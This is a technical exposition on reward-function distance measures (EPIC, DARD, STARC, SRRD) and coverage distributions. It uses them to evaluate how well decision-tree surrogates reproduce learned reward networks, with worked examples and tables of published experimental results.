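The choice of cost function affects which reward the search returns. For N, minimizing the average absolute reward does not return Tree 1, because Tree 1 averages 0.333 and another equivalent reward averages 0.292. That reward gives 0.53 for staying in C, −0.53 for moves that start and end in A or B, and 0 for moves between C and the others, so a tree needs four leaves to represent it instead of two. Jenner and Gleave also use a logarithmic cost function, which penalizes many small rewards more heavily relative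 to a few large ones and narrowly favours Tree 1 over this alternative. In their grid worlds the two cost functions gave nearly the same results, but on the hardest shaped reward in Mountain Car the logarithmic one seemed to do better.

If the surrogate will be a tree, it would arguably make more sense to choose the potential and the tree together, by minimising the average of

[N(s, a, s′) − T(s, a, s′) − γΦ(s′) + Φ(s)]²

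over both the tree T and the potential Φ. One could alternate between the two, fitting the tree to whatever the potential leaves over and then refitting the potential. The tree would then only have to describe what shaping can't.

### What a reader loses without the shaping

All these methods discard the network's actual values, which matter for predicting an alarm with a fixed threshold and for studying how the network predicts human choices. For example, suppose one one-step clip moves from A to C and another stays in C. N gives them 19 and −1, so it predicts with near certainty that a person will prefer the first. Tree 1 gives both 1, so it predicts that a person is equally likely to prefer either. If real people had supplied those comparisons, the shaping might be the most interesting thing the network had learned about them, for example that they reward visible progress.

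An engineer can have both a readable reward and the actual values if the fitting procedure keeps the potential it removed. In the three-state example, Tree 1 and the potential together give all nine values of N, and they are much easier to read separately than a tree with nine leaves. With a real network, the potential would probably be another neural network, but it should be easier to approximate with a small model because it takes a single state as input rather than a whole transition. The tree by itself needs to be scored with EPIC, and the tree and the potential added together with pointwise error.

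## Distances that use the environment's dynamics

EPIC removes shaping by averaging each reward over moves between all pairs of states, but in most environments, most of those moves are impossible. As *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* points out, a ten-by-ten grid has 10,000 pairs of squares, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 different moves.

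This matters for a learned reward because its training data contain only transitions that happened. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. The training data contain no such transition, so the network's output for it is likely to be arbitrarily wrong, and EPIC averages that output into the canonical reward of ordinary transitions.

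Wulfe and colleagues worked with networks and hand-written rewards, but the problem should be at least as bad when one of the rewards is a tree. A tree sorts the robot's teleporting move into one of its leaves and outputs that leaf's constant, which has no reason to match the network's output. The tree and the network could therefore agree on every move the robot can make and still have a large EPIC distance.

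### The three-state example in a corridor

Suppose A, B and C lie along a corridor. The agent can stay put or move to a neighbouring state, but it can't go directly between A and C. The network gives the same rewards as N on the seven possible moves, but gives 0 on the two impossible ones, where N gave 19 and −20.

Tree 1, which gives 1 for entering C, is still equivalent to the network on every move the agent can make, so the two rank all policies in the same order. Yet the EPIC distance between them is 0.53, even when the correlation is computed over only the seven possible moves. The two impossible moves have changed the averages that EPIC uses to estimate the potential. The average reward for leaving A is now 3 instead of 9.33, and for leaving C it is −4 instead of −10.67, so canonicalisation removes only about a third of the shaping.

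### DARD: sampling next states from a model

Wulfe and colleagues' *Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance* (DARD) keeps EPIC's design but draws the next states from a transition model, which predicts where an action leads. The transformed reward is

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

A is a random action, S′ is a state it could lead to from s, and S″ is a state it could lead to from s′. As in EPIC, the distance is the Pearson distance between the two transformed rewards over a coverage distribution.

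The last term makes the shaping cancel. Subtracting the average reward for leaving s removes the potential of s but introduces the potential of S′, and the corresponding step for s′ introduces the potential of S″. The last term cancels both because it contains them with opposite signs. Computing it requires the reward for going from S′ to S″, but S″ is a successor of s′, so the agent may be unable to reach it from S′.

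In the corridor, when the agent moves from A to B, S′ can be A or B and S″ can be A, B or C, so one of the six combinations is the impossible jump from A to C. With actions drawn uniformly from the possible moves, the DARD distance between Tree 1 and the network is 0.33, which is better than EPIC's 0.53 but still not zero.

Wulfe and colleagues tested DARD on two simulated tasks. In Bouncing Balls, an agent steers to a goal while avoiding balls that move at random. In Reacher, a robot arm moves its tip to a target. They measured how far several rewards were from the true one, then trained an agent on each and recorded its average return under the true reward. These are the results when the coverage distribution came from random actions:

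| Reward compared with the true one | Balls: DARD | Balls: EPIC | Balls: return | Arm: DARD | Arm: EPIC | Arm: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward plus shaping | 0 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 | 0 | 78.4 |
| The same, with noise on impossible moves | 0 | 0.642 | 12.2 | 0 | 0.529 | 83.4 |
| Network fitted to shuffled transitions | 0.012 | 0.014 | 11.9 | 0.031 | 0.027 | 80.4 |
| Network fitted to recorded transitions | 0.028 | 0.690 | 12.0 | 0.050 | 0.182 | 82.3 |
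| Network trained on preferences | 0.110 | 0.697 | 10.8 | 0.064 | 0.165 | 32.8 |

Agents trained on the true reward itself scored 9.6 and 82.4.

The researchers trained two networks by regression on the outputs of the shaped true reward. One learned from recorded transitions, and the other from transitions with the next states shuffled, which resemble the impossible moves that EPIC evaluates. Agents trained on the two networks did about equally well, but in Bouncing Balls one network had an EPIC distance of 0.014 from the true reward and the other had a distance of 0.690. On the robot arm, the preference network had a slightly smaller EPIC distance than the network fitted to recorded transitions, although agents trained on the preference network received less than half as much reward.

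DARD ranked the rewards in a sensible order in both tasks, but its distances are a poor guide to how much worse an agent will do. On the robot arm, an increase in distance from 0.050 to 0.064 corresponded to a drop in return from 82.3 to 32.8.

A surrogate is also fitted by regression on another reward's outputs, so this experiment is closer to comparing a tree with a network than most published tests are. Fitting the tree to shuffled transitions too would lower the EPIC distance, but the tree would then use some of its few leaves to copy the network's arbitrary outputs on impossible moves.

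Wulfe and colleagues also scored 128 rewards for the robot arm with randomly chosen weights, many of them very different from the true reward. Rewards with a small DARD distance still usually had a high return. Some of the exceptions gave almost all their reward at the goal, which the agents needed more training time to find.

### Where DARD can go wrong

DARD compares each reward with the rewards of nearby moves, so it works poorly when nearby moves all have similar rewards. In Point Maze, a task with very short time steps, the distance between a learned reward and the true one was 0.195 under DARD and 0.015 under EPIC. When Wulfe and colleagues made the time steps five times longer, the distances fell to 0.016 and 0.006.

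A small tree is likely to have this problem in an extreme form. If every move in the DARD formula falls in a leaf with value c, the transformed reward is

c + γc − c − γc = 0

whatever c is. A tree with a few large leaves therefore has a transformed reward of zero almost everywhere except near the boundaries between leaves, while the network's transformed reward also contains all its small local variations. DARD could then be high for a tree that captures the broad pattern well. Nobody seems to have tested this, but it's a good reason to check how many of a tree's transformed rewards are exactly zero before relying on the distance.

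The transition model can be a simulator or another neural network. In most of Wulfe and colleagues' tests, learned models gave almost the same distances as the simulator. The exception was the robot arm with transitions from an expert agent, where the distance for the network fitted to recorded transitions fell from 0.184 with the simulator to 0.143 with the learned model. The learned model tended to place the arm's tip too far from the target, so it predicted too few cases in which the tip only just reaches the target, where rewards are hardest to get right.

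An inaccurate model can't make two rewards look different if they are equivalent on all transitions, because the shaping cancels out regardless of which next states the model predicts. But it can hide a real difference. Wulfe and colleagues describe a driving model that never predicts a collision. Two rewards that differ only on collisions might then appear equivalent, unless the recorded transitions include collisions.

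Skalse and colleagues have more basic objections. The last term of the formula depends on s and s′ jointly, so it cannot be written as potential-based shaping, and the transformed reward may rank policies differently from the original. Applying the transformation twice can give a different result from applying it once. Wulfe and colleagues also gave no regret bound, so it is unclear whether a small DARD distance guarantees anything about behaviour.

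Their counterexample has three states that follow one another in a fixed cycle, whatever the agent does. Two rewards are zero on every possible move and differ only on impossible ones. Every policy therefore has a return of zero under both rewards, but the DARD distance between them is positive. This version of DARD computes the correlation over all pairs of states, including impossible moves. If it used only possible moves, both transformed rewards would be zero and the distance would be undefined. The corridor example supports the objection without relying on impossible moves, since the distance there is 0.33 over possible moves alone.

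Wulfe and colleagues acknowledge that the last term can include moves outside the training data. They argue that these moves are much closer to real ones than EPIC's are, and that the learned rewards in their tests were not very sensitive to them.

### STARC: removing redistribution as well as shaping

Skalse and colleagues start from a theorem that two rewards rank all policies in the same order in a given environment exactly when they differ only by positive scaling, potential-based shaping and *redistribution over next states*. Redistribution moves reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the average.

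An impossible outcome has zero probability, so changing its reward never changes the average reward. A distance that is unaffected by redistribution is therefore also unaffected by the rewards of impossible moves.

This also affects which trees count as faithful. Suppose a tree can split on the state and the action but not on the next state. If it has a leaf for every state-action pair, and each leaf predicts the network's average reward for that pair, the tree ranks all policies exactly as the network does in that environment. EPIC would still penalize it for missing how the network's reward varies with the next state.

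*STARC*, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, is a family of distances with three steps:

1. Canonicalise each reward, so that rewards differing only by shaping and redistribution become identical.
2. Divide each canonical reward by its size, measured with a chosen norm. If the canonical reward is zero everywhere, leave it at zero.
3. Measure the distance between the results.

The easiest canonicalisation to compute uses a *value function*. For a fixed policy, V(s) is the expected return from state s when the agent follows that policy. Skalse and colleagues' *Value-Adjusted Levelling* (VAL) replaces the reward with

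E[R(s, a, S′) + γV(S′)] − V(s)

where S′ is the next state that the environment produces after action a in state s. Averaging over S′ removes redistribution. The value function removes shaping, because shaping with potential Φ lowers the return from s by Φ(s) under every policy and so changes V to V − Φ. The value terms then add Φ(s) − γΦ(s′) to the canonical reward of each move, which cancels the γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) that the shaping had added.

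In reinforcement learning, this quantity is called the *advantage* of an action. It is how much more expected return the agent gets by taking action a now and then following the fixed policy than by following the policy from the start. VAL therefore compares a tree and a network by how much better or worse each action is than the policy's average under their rewards.

### VAL on the three-state example

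In the original example, where every move is possible, take the policy that chooses all three moves with equal probability. Under Tree 1 it earns an average of 1/3 per step, so V is (1/3)/(1 − 0.9) = 3.33 in every state. The canonical reward is

R(s, a, s′) − 3.33 + 0.9 × 3.33 = R(s, a, s′) − 1/3

This gives 2/3 for entering C and −1/3 for entering A or B. Under N, the values are 3.33 minus the potential, or 3.33, −6.67 and −16.67 for A, B and C. The canonical reward for moving from A to C is

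19 + 0.9 × (−16.67) − 3.33 = 0.67

which is also 2/3. The move from C to A gives −20 + 0.9 × 3.33 + 16.67 = −0.33. These are the same canonical values that EPIC gave.

The match holds for any reward in this example. A random move is equally likely to end in any state, so the expected return after the first step is the same wherever the agent starts. V(s) therefore equals the average reward for leaving s, m(s), plus a constant. EPIC uses m as its potential, and the constants in the two methods shift the reward by the same amount.

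When the L₂ norm is used for both size and distance and the canonical rewards average zero, a STARC distance is twice the corresponding Pearson distance, so it runs from 0 to 2. In the original example, Tree 2 is 1.73 from N and Tree 3 is 1.41, compared with EPIC distances of 0.866 and 0.707. A paper's figures can be compared with EPIC's only once its scale is known.

In the corridor, however, the STARC distance between Tree 1 and the network is zero. This is because VAL uses only rewards that the agent can receive, and on those rewards the two differ only by shaping.

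### Soundness and completeness

Skalse and colleagues prove two guarantees for every STARC distance, for environments with finitely many states and actions. *Soundness* means that a small distance limits the harm from using one reward in place of another. Suppose that someone changes an agent's policy in a way that doesn't lower its return under the surrogate. Then

return lost under the network ≤ U × (best − worst return under the network) × distance

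U depends on the environment and on the STARC distance chosen, but not on the two rewards.

The guarantee covers any such change of policy, including one partway through training. The four-leaf tree from the error-versus-size curve shows why that is useful. In the original example, the tree's best policy is the right one. But starting from A, the return under the tree is 50.3 for shuttling between A and C, and only 40.5 for going to C through B and staying there. Under N, those returns are 5.3 and 9. Training on the tree could therefore move an agent from staying at C to shuttling, which is worse under N, before it finds the best policy.

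*Completeness* is the reverse guarantee. If the distance is large, the two rewards must order some pair of policies differently, with a loss at least proportional to the distance. (If one reward makes all policies equal, the pair may be tied under that reward.) A large distance therefore always reflects a disagreement that could affect behaviour in that environment, though it may not affect the best policy. For example, the four-leaf tree's STARC distance from N is 0.94, but an agent trained to optimality on the tree would have no regret.

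EPIC isn't complete. In the corridor, it gives a distance of 0.53 between two rewards that rank all policies alike. Skalse and colleagues give another example that works in every environment. Both rewards are zero except for one action in one state, where one outcome earns 1 and another earns a small positive amount. The two amounts are swapped between the rewards. Under both, a policy does better by taking that action in that state more often and earlier, so the ranking of policies is the same, but the EPIC distance is positive.

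Skalse and colleagues also prove that any two sound and complete distances agree up to constant factors. They conclude that one shouldn't expect to improve on STARC substantially. This holds for the form of the guarantee, but constant factors can matter a great deal in practice. They prove that U exists but don't calculate it for a given task, so the theorem doesn't give a threshold for calling a tree faithful.

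### Why EPIC has a regret bound but isn't sound

EPIC isn't sound, despite Gleave and colleagues' regret bound. Their bound is proportional to the norm of the reward, while soundness requires a bound proportional to the range of returns that policies can earn.

These scales can be very different. Suppose that in the corridor a network gives a reward of 1 for entering C and a tree gives 1 for entering A, but both give 100 for the impossible jump from A to C. The shared 100 dominates both canonical rewards, so the EPIC distance is only 0.015 over all nine moves and 0.02 over the seven possible ones. Yet an agent trained on the tree goes to A, where it earns nothing under the network.

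The regret bound still holds, because the 100 also makes the norm of the network's reward very large. The bound therefore allows a regret of several hundred, although an agent can earn at most 10. Skalse and colleagues use a general form of this construction in their proof, where they take two opposite rewards, shrink them, and add a large redistribution term to both.

The range of returns seems the better scale for judging a surrogate in a fixed environment. A tree could get a low EPIC distance by reproducing the network's largest errors on impossible moves.

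### How well the distances track regret

Skalse and colleagues tested 223 ways of comparing rewards in random environments, where EPIC had a correlation of 0.778 with regret. They used a discount of 0.95 and made most transitions practically impossible, so each action could lead to about five states on average. The rewards were random numbers, some of which were shaped, rescaled or shifted by a constant.

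Two random rewards are nearly always unrelated, so almost all the distances would have been large. The researchers therefore also created intermediate rewards by moving from one reward towards the other in 16 steps. For each resulting pair, they calculated the regret of using each reward's optimal policy under the other reward, as a share of the range of returns, and averaged the two regrets.

The table shows how strongly each type of distance correlated with regret. The last column gives the best result for any combination of norms, including norms that weight each transition by its probability.

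| Canonicalisation | L₂ norms | L₁ norms | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.618 | 0.597 | 0.633 |
| EPIC | 0.778 | 0.814 | 0.830 |
| DARD | 0.782 | 0.824 | 0.861 |
| VAL without averaging over next states | 0.782 | 0.800 | 0.876 |
| VAL (STARC) | 0.856 | 0.873 | 0.873 |

STARC did clearly better than EPIC and DARD with L₂ norms, which those two normally use. Switching to the L₁ norm, which adds up absolute differences instead of giving large ones extra weight, raised STARC's correlation from 0.856 to 0.873. The VAL canonicalisation also beat EPIC's in 40 of the 42 combinations of norms.

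The version of VAL without averaging removes shaping but not redistribution. With L₂ norms it did no better than DARD, so the value function alone doesn't explain STARC's advantage. With probability-weighted norms it had the highest correlation of all, 0.876, although it isn't a STARC distance. Skalse and colleagues suggest that this weighting has a similar effect to removing redistribution, because it gives impossible transitions zero weight.

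This suggests that anyone who already computes EPIC can improve it with little extra work by weighting the L₂ norms by transition probability, which raised its correlation from 0.778 to 0.823. Gleave and colleagues did something similar in their experiments by taking the correlation over recorded transitions. Skalse and colleagues' headline figure for EPIC weights all transitions equally, so it may understate how well EPIC works in normal use.

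The choice of norms can also make a distance a poor predictor of regret. One combination reduced EPIC's correlation with regret to 0.052. Even among the STARC distances, which all have the same guarantees, correlations ranged from 0.707 to 0.873.

This experiment did not test any trees. Ignoring impossible moves should still be an advantage for trees, because that advantage depends on the environment. The ranking of the norms may change, since a tree is more likely than a random reward to have a few large errors.

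### SRRD: when only a sample of rewards is available

Sometimes the rewards come from a log, and nobody can evaluate them on new transitions. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* proposes the *Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance* (SRRD) for this case. Its canonical reward has eight terms:

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄) + γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅)]

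S₁ contains states that follow s′ in the sample, and S₂ contains non-terminal states that follow s. S₃ contains every state where a recorded transition starts, and S₄ every state where one ends. S₅ and S₆ contain the states that follow those in S₁ and S₂, respectively.

The first four terms resemble EPIC's, but each average now uses its own set of states, so the potentials of S₁ to S₄ no longer cancel. The next four terms remove these potentials. They also introduce the potentials of S₅ and S₆, but each of these appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. Most of the terms follow transitions that occur in the data. The last two can require transitions between unconnected states, but the sample should contain at least some of those they need.

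The paper uses an example with eight states to show how missing transitions affect EPIC. The canonical reward for one move should be zero however the reward is shaped. Over 1,000 random shapings, the standard deviation of that canonical reward was 0 with complete data, 2.84 with about a third of the transitions missing, and 7.36 with 77% missing.

A theorem in the paper ranks the three methods by how much shaping can remain relative to the size of the reward. If M is the largest potential and Z is the largest unshaped reward, the upper bounds are M/(3Z) for SRRD, 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/Z for EPIC. The ranking is weaker evidence than it appears because the worst-case bound on the remaining shaping itself is 2M for all three methods. The ranking comes from dividing by an upper limit on the canonical reward, which grows with the number of terms in each method's formula. According to the paper,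 the actual order may differ.

The experiments are more convincing. In the first, the researchers compared samples from a reward with samples from a shaped copy of it, so the correct distance was zero. They used a 20-by-20 grid and a simplified Bouncing Balls, collected between 1 and 2,000 episodes, and ran 200 trials at each setting. SRRD's distances approached zero with less data than DARD's or EPIC's. When the agent could move only to neighbouring squares, the samples covered less than 10% of all conceivable transitions, and EPIC did little better than a correlation between the raw rewards.

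The second experiment used the distances to identify agents. The researchers assigned or inferred a reward for each set of an agent's trajectories, then identified the agent from the most similar rewards whose agents were known. They tried four kinds of reward in seven settings, including StarCraft II and hospital records. Average accuracy over the 28 combinations was 73.6% with SRRD, 70.0% with DARD, 69.9% with EPIC and 67.3% with raw rewards. SRRD was significantly better than EPIC in 22 combinations and better than DARD in 24. The largest gain was in a drone-combat game, where accuracy for one kind of inferred reward was 78.3% with SRRD and 63.7% with EPIC.

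This shows that SRRD is better at grouping rewards from the same agent, but not whether the distance predicts regret. The experiments also leave out STARC and contain no surrogates. Most of SRRD's advantage disappears when one can run both the tree and the network. Filling in the missing transitions could even be a disadvantage, because the last two terms would then include many impossible transitions.

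### Whether the value function costs too much

*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* criticizes STARC for relying on value functions. Calculating a value function takes repeated passes over the states or, in a large environment, a separate neural network. The paper argues that this can take about as much computation as training a policy, which direct comparisons of rewards are supposed to avoid.

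According to Skalse and colleagues, any fixed policy works, including one that acts at random. Their approach doesn't require a search for a good policy, so a failed search can't distort the result. It also doesn't require the environment's transition probabilities, because running the policy and observing what happens is enough.

The work of comparing a tree with a network seems manageable, because both rewards can use the same recorded episodes and only the scoring has to be repeated. Accuracy is a bigger concern, because any errors in the estimated state values act as a potential and leave shaping in the canonical reward. In Skalse and colleagues' own test on a simulated robot arm, the estimated distances ranked the rewards correctly but were much too large.

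### When the environment may change

DARD and STARC compare two rewards in one environment. EPIC doesn't depend on the environment's dynamics, which is an advantage if the agent will later be used in a different environment.

Suppose an action on a slippery floor succeeds half the time. The network gives 10 for success and 0 for failure, while a tree that can't split on the outcome gives 5 either way. Both give 6 to a safer action, and nothing else depends on the choice. Each action has the same average reward under the network and the tree, so the STARC distance is zero and the safer action is better under both. If somebody dries the floor and the first action now succeeds nine times in ten, its average reward rises to 9 under the network but stays at 5 under the tree, so it becomes the better choice only under the network. The EPIC distance would have been above zero even before the floor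 was dried.

Skalse and colleagues reply that one can calculate STARC with the dynamics of the environment where the agent will be used. This works if those dynamics are known, and here it would reveal the problem. If they aren't known, EPIC is safer, but only if the network's outputs on unfamiliar transitions are meaningful. Otherwise, a large EPIC distance could mean either that the tree would fail in a new environment or that the network is extrapolating badly. Calculating both distances helps to separate these cases from an ordinary poor fit. If STARC is small and EPIC is large, the tree and the network disagree about outcomes that are impossible in the current environment or that average out there, and an engineer can inspect those transitions individually.

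### Choosing a distance

The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents EPIC, DARD and STARC as the distances for evaluating reward models, and describes them as especially suitable when a dataset includes the true rewards. This condition is always met when evaluating a surrogate, because the network can label any dataset with the rewards the surrogate should reproduce.

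| Situation | Suitable distance | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| The environment is fixed and someone can run a policy in it | STARC, probably with L₁ norms | Sampled next states and the value function of one policy for each reward |
| The agent will work in a different environment with known dynamics | STARC, calculated for that environment | A simulator of the new environment |
| The dynamics may change in unknown ways | EPIC | A network whose outputs on unfamiliar transitions are meaningful |
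| Only a one-step transition model is available | DARD, if rewards differ clearly between nearby moves | An accurate model and a tree that isn't flat across most moves |
| The network's rewards exist only in a log | SRRD | Recorded transitions that connect to one another |

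## Which states and transitions to measure over

Every fidelity score is an average over a coverage distribution that the evaluator has to choose. The same tree can look almost perfect under one distribution and useless under another.

### How coverage changes a score

In the three-state example, the network N without its shaping gives 1 for entering C and 0 otherwise. Tree 3 gives 2 for entering A, 0 for B and 1 for C. The two agree exactly about B and C and disagree badly about A, so the EPIC distance between them depends on how many of the sampled transitions enter A. In this table, the remaining transitions are split equally between B and C:

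| Share of transitions entering A | Tree 2's distance from N | Tree 3's distance from N |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 0.866 | 0.707 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.807 | 0.508 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.741 | 0.194 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.718 | 0.063 |

Tree 3's distance of 0.063 corresponds to a correlation of 0.992, which most people would accept, even though the best policy under Tree 3 is still to go to A and stay there, with a regret of 10 under N. Tree 2 has the same regret, but its distance stays large because it gives B and C the same reward, an error that can be detected without entering A. Coverage like that in the last row can easily arise by accident if A is hard to reach.

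To see which transitions matter for regret, write G_N and G_T for returns under the network and the tree, and π_N and π_T for the policies that maximise them. The regret is

G_N(π_N) − G_N(π_T) = [G_N(π_N) − G_T(π_N)] + [G_T(π_N) − G_T(π_T)] + [G_T(π_T) − G_N(π_T)]

The middle bracket is never positive, because π_T is the best policy under the tree. So the regret is at most the amount by which the tree undervalues the network's best policy, plus the amount by which it overvalues π_T.

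For Tree 3 and the unshaped N, with A as the starting state, the brackets are 0, −10 and 20. The tree gives the network's best policy the correct value of 10. All the harmful error is in the move from A to A, which an agent trained on N never makes.

### What different kinds of coverage can show

The easiest transitions to obtain are the ones the network learned from, such as the clips that people compared. The network's outputs are most likely to be meaningful on these transitions, so they are useful for studying what it learned from people. They don't show how the network and the surrogate behave beyond the training data.

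Taking random actions requires no trained agent and thoroughly explores the area around the start state. In a task that requires skill, though, random actions seldom reach the later stages. For example, moving an aircraft's controls at random would rarely line it up with a runway, so the resulting data would reveal little about how a surrogate scores landings.

Expert behaviour reaches the runway but includes few mistakes, so it can't show whether the surrogate penalises mistakes as the network does. In the three-state example, an agent that is optimal under N only enters C. Its transitions all have the same canonical reward, so the EPIC distance is undefined.

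One solution is to score every available action in each state an expert visited. An agent that has settled in C could move to A, move to B or stay. The unshaped N gives these actions 0, 0 and 1, and Tree 3 gives them 2, 0 and 1. The correlation is zero and the distance is 0.707, which shows the tree's error about A even though the agent never went there. This is also the right comparison for explaining an agent's past choices, since an explanation of why it stayed in C has to account for the moves it didn't make.

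A mixture of expert and random actions covers more states and transitions. The expert actions take the agent to distant parts of the environment, and the random actions move it off the best route once it is there.

Bewley and colleagues get a similar variety from a single planner. For each task in their flight simulator, they used it to generate 200 trajectories for comparing reward models. The planner proposes action sequences, keeps the best quarter, proposes new ones similar to those, and repeats. They had it optimise the oracle's reward but randomised the amount of planning in each episode, using 1 to 50 rounds with 4 to 50 sequences per round. The resulting flights ranged from barely better than random to nearly optimal.

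They wanted one common set of both good and bad flights, so that the comparison would cover many plausible policies and wouldn't depend on which reward model had produced the data. When comparing a tree with a network, the planner could optimise the network's reward, but then every flight would be a more or less competent attempt at what the network rewards. If the tree overvalues a manoeuvre that the network doesn't favour, the set may contain no examples of it, so the planner should arguably optimise the tree's reward in half of the episodes.

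Uniform sampling gives every possible transition the same weight, which works well in a small grid. With dozens of state variables, nearly all the samples would be situations the agent never meets. Drawing the state and the next state independently is worse, because most of the resulting transitions are impossible.

The most direct way to cover the transitions that determine regret is to train one agent on the network and another on the surrogate, then pool their transitions. In the three-state example, half of the pooled transitions enter C and half enter A. N gives a higher reward for entering C and Tree 3 gives a higher reward for entering A, so the EPIC distance is 1, the maximum. With only two distinct values, the distance can only be 0 or 1, so it shows the direction of the tree's error but not its size. The drawback is the time and compute needed to train the agents.

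### The PointMaze experiment

Gleave and colleagues tested how much coverage matters in PointMaze, where an agent must go around a wall to reach a goal. They compared several rewards with the true one, so the results concern learned rewards rather than trees fitted to networks.

One network was trained by regression on the true rewards and another on preferences between short trajectories. Two more came from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which learns a reward from demonstrations while training an agent. One AIRL network took only the state as input, and the other took both the state and the action.

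The researchers also designed a reward called Mirage to make the distances misleading. It is identical to the true reward except near one "mirage" state, where it is higher than at the goal. That state is far from the agent's start, on the other side of the wall and away from the best route.

They measured distances over transitions from a random policy, an expert policy, and a mixture that switched between the two with a probability of 0.05 at each step. They then trained new agents on each reward, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. The table gives the EPIC distances from the true reward and the agents' average returns under the true reward, over nine training runs:

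| Reward | EPIC: random | EPIC: expert | EPIC: mixed | Return: original maze | Return: new maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00006 | 0.00005 | 0.00004 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
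| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

EPIC ranked the four learned rewards in the same order under all three distributions, and each reward's distance changed by less than a factor of two. The distances also separated good rewards from bad ones in the new maze, even though Gleave and colleagues had calculated them in the original maze.

Agents trained on Mirage did about as badly as those trained on the worst of the learned rewards, but only the mixture coverage revealed the problem. Under random or expert coverage, Mirage appeared closer to the true reward than any of the learned rewards did.

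Under random coverage, the 95% confidence interval for Mirage's distance over 30 repeats ran from 0.003 to 0.035, an uncertainty about as large as the distance itself. For the learned rewards, the uncertainty was below 1%. When a distance varies this much between samples, a few rare transitions probably determine it, and it's worth finding out which ones. The results under expert coverage showed no sign of this problem, because the distance was practically zero in every repeat.

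The AIRL networks also show why it is risky to measure only on data from training. The agents trained alongside them had returns of −5.43 and −5.05, about as good as agents trained on the true reward, while new agents trained on the finished networks got −27.3 and −30.7. Gleave and colleagues conclude that these rewards were reasonable on the transitions the original agents made but not elsewhere. Agreement between a surrogate and such a network on those transitions alone is therefore little evidence of what a new agent would learn from either.

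The other two distances in the experiment were more sensitive to coverage. Episode Return Correlation (ERC) compares the returns of whole trajectories, and NPEC searches for the closest equivalent reward.

| Reward | NPEC: random | NPEC: expert | NPEC: mixed | ERC: random | ERC: expert | ERC: mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00004 | 0.003 | 0.00001 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Regression | 0.001 | 0.039 | 0.0004 | 0.010 | 0.091 | 0.002 |
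| Preferences | 0.009 | 1.333 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.360 | 0.020 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.817 | 2.706 | 0.488 | 0.549 | 0.523 | 0.240 |
| AIRL, state and action | 1.067 | 2.040 | 1.039 | 0.803 | 0.722 | 0.964 |
| Mirage | 0.0007 | 0.006 | 0.597 | 0.035 | below 0.00001 | 0.166 |

Under random coverage, the NPEC distance from the true reward was 96 times as large for the state-only AIRL reward as for the preference reward, but under expert coverage it was only twice as large. For ERC, the ratio fell from 22 to about 1.5. An engineer who used NPEC with expert coverage would have rejected the preference network, even though agents trained on it did nearly as well as those trained on the true reward. Like EPIC, NPEC and ERC failed to detect Mirage under either random or expert coverage.

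Gleave and colleagues also tried four deliberately bad distributions. One drew the state, action and next state independently from the random policy's transitions. Another filled in states with random noise. A third confined the random policy to a tiny square that excluded the goal, and the last came from a policy that headed for the corner opposite the goal. These are the EPIC distances:

| Reward | Independent draws | Noise | Tiny square | Wrong corner |
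|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 0.128 | 0.398 | 0.705 | 0.206 |
| Preferences | 0.147 | 0.433 | 0.463 | 0.349 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.573 | 0.541 | 0.713 | 0.710 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.771 | 0.628 | 0.558 | 0.669 |
| Mirage | 0.042 | 0.00006 | 0.00003 | 0.00005 |

The paper reports that EPIC's ranking of the learned rewards changed under only one of these distributions, but in its results the ranking changed under two, since the AIRL rewards also swap places in the wrong-corner column. The tiny square is particularly misleading because the regression network appears almost as far from the true reward as the worse AIRL network.

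Mirage scored closest to the true reward in all four columns. Of the seven distributions in the experiment, only the mixture revealed its flaw. Even very broad sampling can miss one small region, so the samples need to broadly cover the states that an agent could reach and might seek out.

### What the regret bound implies about coverage

EPIC's regret bound includes a factor K, which measures how much more often an optimal policy can make a transition than the transition appears in the coverage distribution. If an agent makes a transition that the coverage distribution omits, no finite K exists and the bound guarantees nothing.

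Suppose that in the three-state example the current state is equally likely to be A, B or C, and a share p of transitions enter A. The move from A to A then has probability p/3. An agent trained on Tree 3 eventually makes this move at every step, so K is 3/p, which is 9 when a third of transitions enter A and 3,000 when one in a thousand does. Between these two cases, Tree 3's EPIC distance falls from 0.707 to 0.063, but its regret bound rises from 588 to about 21,400. Checking the bound as well as the distance would reveal that the better score came from worse coverage.

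The same example shows that low error can coexist with high regret, the problem that Fluri and colleagues warn about. Tree 3 is off by 2 on moves into A and exact elsewhere, so its mean absolute error against the unshaped N is 2p. With a small enough p, Tree 3 meets any positive error threshold, yet the coverage still includes all nine moves and the regret is still 10.

If coverage is fixed and includes every move, a small enough error guarantees low regret. The simple bound from the section on EPIC is 2Kδ/(1 − γ), where δ is the mean absolute error. With p at one in a thousand, guaranteeing a regret below 10 requires an error below 1/6,000. Tree 3's error of 0.002 is twelve times that limit. Its bound is 120 whatever the value of p, because lowering p raises K by the same factor that it lowers the error.

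Gleave and colleagues recommend broad coverage of *plausible* transitions. If coverage is uniform over every combination of state, action and next state, K can be as high as the number of combinations, which is 50,000 for a ten-by-ten grid with five actions. If each action has only one possible result in each state, only 500 of these can happen, and restricting coverage to them lowers the limit on K a hundredfold.

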